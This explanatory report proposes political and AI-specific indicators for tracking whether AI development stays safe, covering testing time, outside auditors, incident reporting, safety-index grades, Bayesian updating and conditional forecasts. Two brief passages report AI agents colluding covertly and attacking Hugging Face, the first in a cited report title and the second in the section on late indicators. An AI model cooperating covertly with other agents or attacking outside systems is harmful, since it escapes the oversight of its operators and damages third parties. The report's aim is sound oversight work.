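### Indicators for each requirement

Each of the five requirements of safe development can have one political indicator and one more closely tied to AI. Averaging them all into one score would be a mistake, because gains on some requirements can hide a serious loss on another. Suppose a country scores 8 out of 10 on every requirement. The next year, its scores for rules and for relations with its rival rise to 10, but a few people take control of its strongest AI, and its score for accountable control drops to 3. The average falls only from 8 to 7.8, even though those few people might now be able to rule without anyone's consent.

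| Requirement | Political indicator | Nearer AI indicator | Updates | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time and money for safety work | Gap in months between the best American and Chinese models | Days of testing before release; pledges to pause | Monthly; at each release | Two leading companies halve their testing time in a year, or drop a pledge and cite a rival |
| Reliable outside information | V-Dem scores for free expression and for watchdogs outside Congress | Outside testers' access; incident reports; whistleblower protection | Yearly; at each release or incident | A tester loses access, or the right to publish, after a bad result |
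| Enforceable rules | V-Dem scores for legislative and judicial limits; obedience to court orders | Whether an authority can legally block a model, and does | Yearly; as events happen | Officials ignore a final court order or exempt a favoured company |
| Agreement between rivals | US–China tension index; whether planned talks take place | A shared list of incidents to report, and use of the channel | Monthly; at each meeting | Talks lapse with no new date, or a government hides a serious incident |
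| Control by more than a few people | Congressional oversight; dismissals of inspectors general | Who can overrule a president or chief executive on using the strongest models | Yearly; as events happen | One person gains sole authority over a leading model |

The warnings are initial judgements, since nobody has the data to calculate them. Comparing indicators in pairs helps to separate causes. If companies cut their testing while Chinese models fall further behind, fear of China is an unlikely explanation and commercial competition is a better one. If Congress stops investigating but outside testers keep their access, the political damage has not yet affected the laboratories.

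### The nearer indicators in late 2026

Companies don't report their testing time in any standard form, so the best evidence comes from leaks. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers less than a week with a new model, compared with six months for GPT-4. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers found some dangerous abilities only two months into the work. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. That may be true, and the number of days is a weak measure of testing because a thousand automated tests run overnight could find more problems than two weeks of manual testing. A useful record would include the number of tests and the staff assigned to them.

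The public release may also be the wrong date to count back from, because employees use new models first. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) advises OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before it becomes widespread.

Governments sometimes add time for testing before a model's public release. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI initially limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted to assess what it could do. OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July.

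The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some now make their pledge conditional on what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) points out that this voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement. These conditions are unusually direct evidence that competition reduces caution, since the companies themselves cite competitors as the reason. But most of those competitors are American, so the change is only weak evidence about the effect of rivalry with China.

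Outside testers may soon get more access. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group called the Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. An auditor whom the company chooses and pays has a reason not to upset it, so the main thing to track is whether auditors can publish bad results.

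Congress is also considering three bills that would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models even before internal use, while the other two would rely on independent organisations. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, but most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months. None of the bills has passed, so the legal authority in the table's third row is still mostly a proposal.

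At its first meeting in October, the Super Intelligence Force put Emil Michael in charge of setting up an incident reporting system (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). Michael is the Pentagon official whose memo held Anthropic's statements to the press against it, so a company might hesitate to send him an embarrassing report. The number of reports would be hard to interpret anyway, because it rises both when more incidents occur and when companies become more honest. The delay between an incident and the first report is a better measure, as is the share of incidents that outsiders reveal first.

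Reading only a company's whistleblowing policy can make its protections look stronger than they are. The Future of Life Institute scored Meta's policy reasonably well but criticised the company for enforcing an agreement that forbids people from criticising Meta. The institute also urged three Chinese companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek, to establish and publicise whistleblowing policies. Retaliation lawsuits and the terms of severance agreements would show more about whether employees can safely speak out.

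### The AI Safety Index

The institute, a non-profit organisation that campaigns for limits on AI, combines many of these measures in its index about twice a year. For the July 2026 edition it collected evidence on nine companies under 37 headings, partly from a questionnaire it sent them. Seven experts then graded each company in six areas, choosing their own weights. The Future of Life Institute gives these overall results:

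| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | F |
| xAI | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F |
| Mistral | not graded | F | F |

Four companies' grades fell and only Meta's rose, but letter grades exaggerate small changes. OpenAI scored 2.28 and would have kept its C+ with 2.30. The overall grade is an average, so it also hides a company's weakest area. Anthropic earned a B+ for sharing information but a D+ for existential safety, which covers its plans for controlling AI much stronger than today's. For tracking safe development, the last column matters more than the other two.

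The index partly measures openness, because the experts can't give much credit for precautions that a company keeps secret. It also offers little evidence of a simple link between good politics and careful companies. Mistral came last although it is based in France, where the European Union's relatively strict AI law applies, and the three failing companies come from the United States, China and Europe. Nine companies are too few to show whether such a link exists. Mistral's models are also less capable than the leaders', so it may have seen less need for elaborate precautions.

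### How much one sign should count

Suppose an observer gives the United States and China a 10% chance of agreeing within a year to limit AI development. Then the two governments publish a shared list of incidents they will report to each other. She thinks they would be twice as likely to do this if an agreement were coming, say 60% against 30%. In 1,000 situations like this one, she would expect:

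| | Agreement | No agreement |
|---|---|---|
| They publish a list | 60 | 270 |
| They don't | 40 | 630 |

An agreement follows in 60 of the 330 cases with a list, so the chance rises from 10% to about 18%. Bayes' rule gives the same result more quickly with odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. A list is twice as likely when an agreement follows as when one doesn't, so the odds double to 2 to 9, which is a chance of 2 in 11, or about 18%.

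If the governments don't publish a list, the chance drops to 40 in 670, or 6%. This half of the calculation is easy to forget because newspapers rarely report that a list wasn't published.

Another equally strong sign from a separate source would change the odds to 4 to 9, or 31%. But if the observer reads about the same list in another newspaper, she has learned nothing new and should stay at 18%. If she counted ten articles about the list as ten separate signs, she would wrongly go from 10% to 99%.

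Shared sources are often harder to spot than this. Two democracy ratings may come from experts who follow the same news, or two tension indices may both count newspaper articles. When two such measures move together, the observer should ask how likely the second movement was once she had seen the first. If it was only 1.2 times as likely when an agreement was coming as when none was, the chance of an agreement rises from 18% to 21%, not 31%.

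It is hard to estimate how much such a list raises the chance of an agreement, because governments have never made an AI agreement of this kind and there are no past cases to count. If such a list could be anywhere from 1.2 to 4 times as likely when an agreement is coming as when one isn't, the chance of an agreement after seeing one is between 12% and 31%.

### Asking what would change informed opinion

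A conditional forecast estimates the chance of one event assuming another happens. Researchers can use such forecasts to identify in advance which indicators deserve attention. An early attempt, described in Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future*, started from three scenarios for the AI industry and US–China tension and used a crowd of forecasters to look for signs of change over the following five years.

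For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters (people with outstanding records at predicting world events). Each interviewee gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named earlier events that would change that estimate. These events can be drawn as the branches of a tree. The researchers turned them into 75 precise questions and asked eight superforecasters and eleven experts to rate the most promising.

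They measured each question by how much its answer would reduce a person's uncertainty about extinction, on average. A question has no value to someone whose forecast would be the same whatever the answer. It is most valuable when the answer could plausibly go either way and would change the forecast a lot.

The question about 2030 that both groups rated highest was whether AI systems would shut large numbers of people out of voting, their bank accounts, travel, the internet, housing or jobs. One superforecaster thought this had only a 0.5% chance of happening but would raise the risk of extinction from 0.1% to 10%. Learning the answer would remove a quarter of that person's uncertainty. The other superforecasters hardly changed their forecasts on average, so the question topped the superforecasters' list because of one person's forecast.

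Two other questions come close to the subject of rivalry and democratic decline. The figures show how many times higher the forecast of extinction would be if the event happened:

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI shuts many people out of voting, money or travel by 2030 | 13.4 | 1.9 |
| AI arms race with no clear winner by 2030 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Failing institutions by 2050 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

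Neither an arms race nor failing institutions would have changed these forecasters' minds much, but the wording of the questions makes this weaker evidence against the claim that politics affects AI risk. The arms-race question would be answered "yes" if private investment in AI were very high and no technology company were far more valuable than the next, even if the United States and China were on excellent terms. A dramatic fall in American charitable donations would be enough to count as "failing institutions". And because the forecasts were about extinction, a coup that left the population alive would not have counted.

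The comparison also understates the effect of a race, because the experts' original forecast already allowed for a 38% chance of one. A figure of 1.1 therefore implies they thought the risk roughly 17% higher with a race than without. But only four experts answered that question, and McCaslin and colleagues found no statistically significant differences between the questions in either group.

Still, the table shows that forecasters were unmoved by a general decline in institutions, while at least some worried a great deal about AI directly taking away people's political and economic freedom. This suggests that observers might do better to watch for governments using AI to remove particular rights than to wait for a national democracy score to fall.

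A newer survey covers democracy directly, but it looks at how AI progress might affect democracy rather than the reverse. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked forecasters to compare slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. The median expert put the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity by 2100 at 2% with slow progress and 10% with rapid progress. With rapid progress, the median expert also saw a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies would become authoritarian by 2040.

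Those answers concern what AI does to politics. To test the original claim, researchers could ask forecasters how likely it is that a leading company will release a model against an outside tester's advice by the end of 2028. Forecasters would give one estimate assuming the American democracy score recovers to 0.70 and another assuming it stays below 0.60. They would learn the result within about two years, but nobody could score a forecast whose condition didn't come true.

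### How tracking fails

The worst problem is that there are almost no cases to learn from, whereas weather forecasters can check their predictions every day. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that most research on forecasting accuracy covers periods of two years or less, and that little evidence exists on whether conditional forecasts are accurate. Some of their forecasters at first gave answers that contradicted one another. When the 2030 questions are settled, the researchers can check whether people change their minds as they predicted, but that won't show whether they were right to change them.

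A partial remedy is to test indicators against smaller and more frequent outcomes. Leading companies release many models a year, so researchers could find out within a few years whether models tested for less time have more serious flaws. If they don't, the table should no longer include days of testing as an indicator.

Indicators of rare events also give many false alarms. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance in any year, and an indicator gives a warning before 90% of disasters but also in 10% of ordinary years. Over 1,000 years it would give 9 correct warnings and 99 false ones. With five such independent indicators, at least one would give a false warning in about 41% of ordinary years. One warning is a good reason to hold a hearing or ask a company for its records, which costs little, but a government should want several warnings from separate sources before it does something as expensive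 as halting development.

Governments and companies can manipulate the measures they control. A company that knows outsiders are counting its testing days can raise the count by starting tests on an unfinished version of the model. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier AI in August 2026 but chose not to publish it, so if officials announce that a model has passed, outsiders can't tell whether the test was hard. Court records and statements by independent testers are more trustworthy because the government and the companies can't easily rewrite them.

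Some indicators change too late to help. V-Dem publishes its scores only once a year, and even the AI Safety Index stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A government's defiance of a final court order would become public quickly, but the courts would already have failed by then. The table therefore also includes earlier, less dramatic signs, such as dismissals of inspectors general, even though they will produce more false alarms.

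Finally, people may agree that something has changed but disagree about whether it is good for safety. On 12 June 2026, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models. Someone worried about weak rules could welcome this as proof that the government can restrict a dangerous product, while someone worried about concentrated power could object that the executive had decided alone who may use the strongest AI. Two careful observers could therefore enter the suspension in different rows of the table, one as an improvement and the other as a warning.

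The forecasters had a similar difficulty. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict a model's initial release on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this by 2030. The June order didn't count because both models had already been released. Observers can avoid some of these arguments by writing down beforehand what would count and whether it would be good or bad. If they can't agree on that, they should record the event without treating it as a warning.
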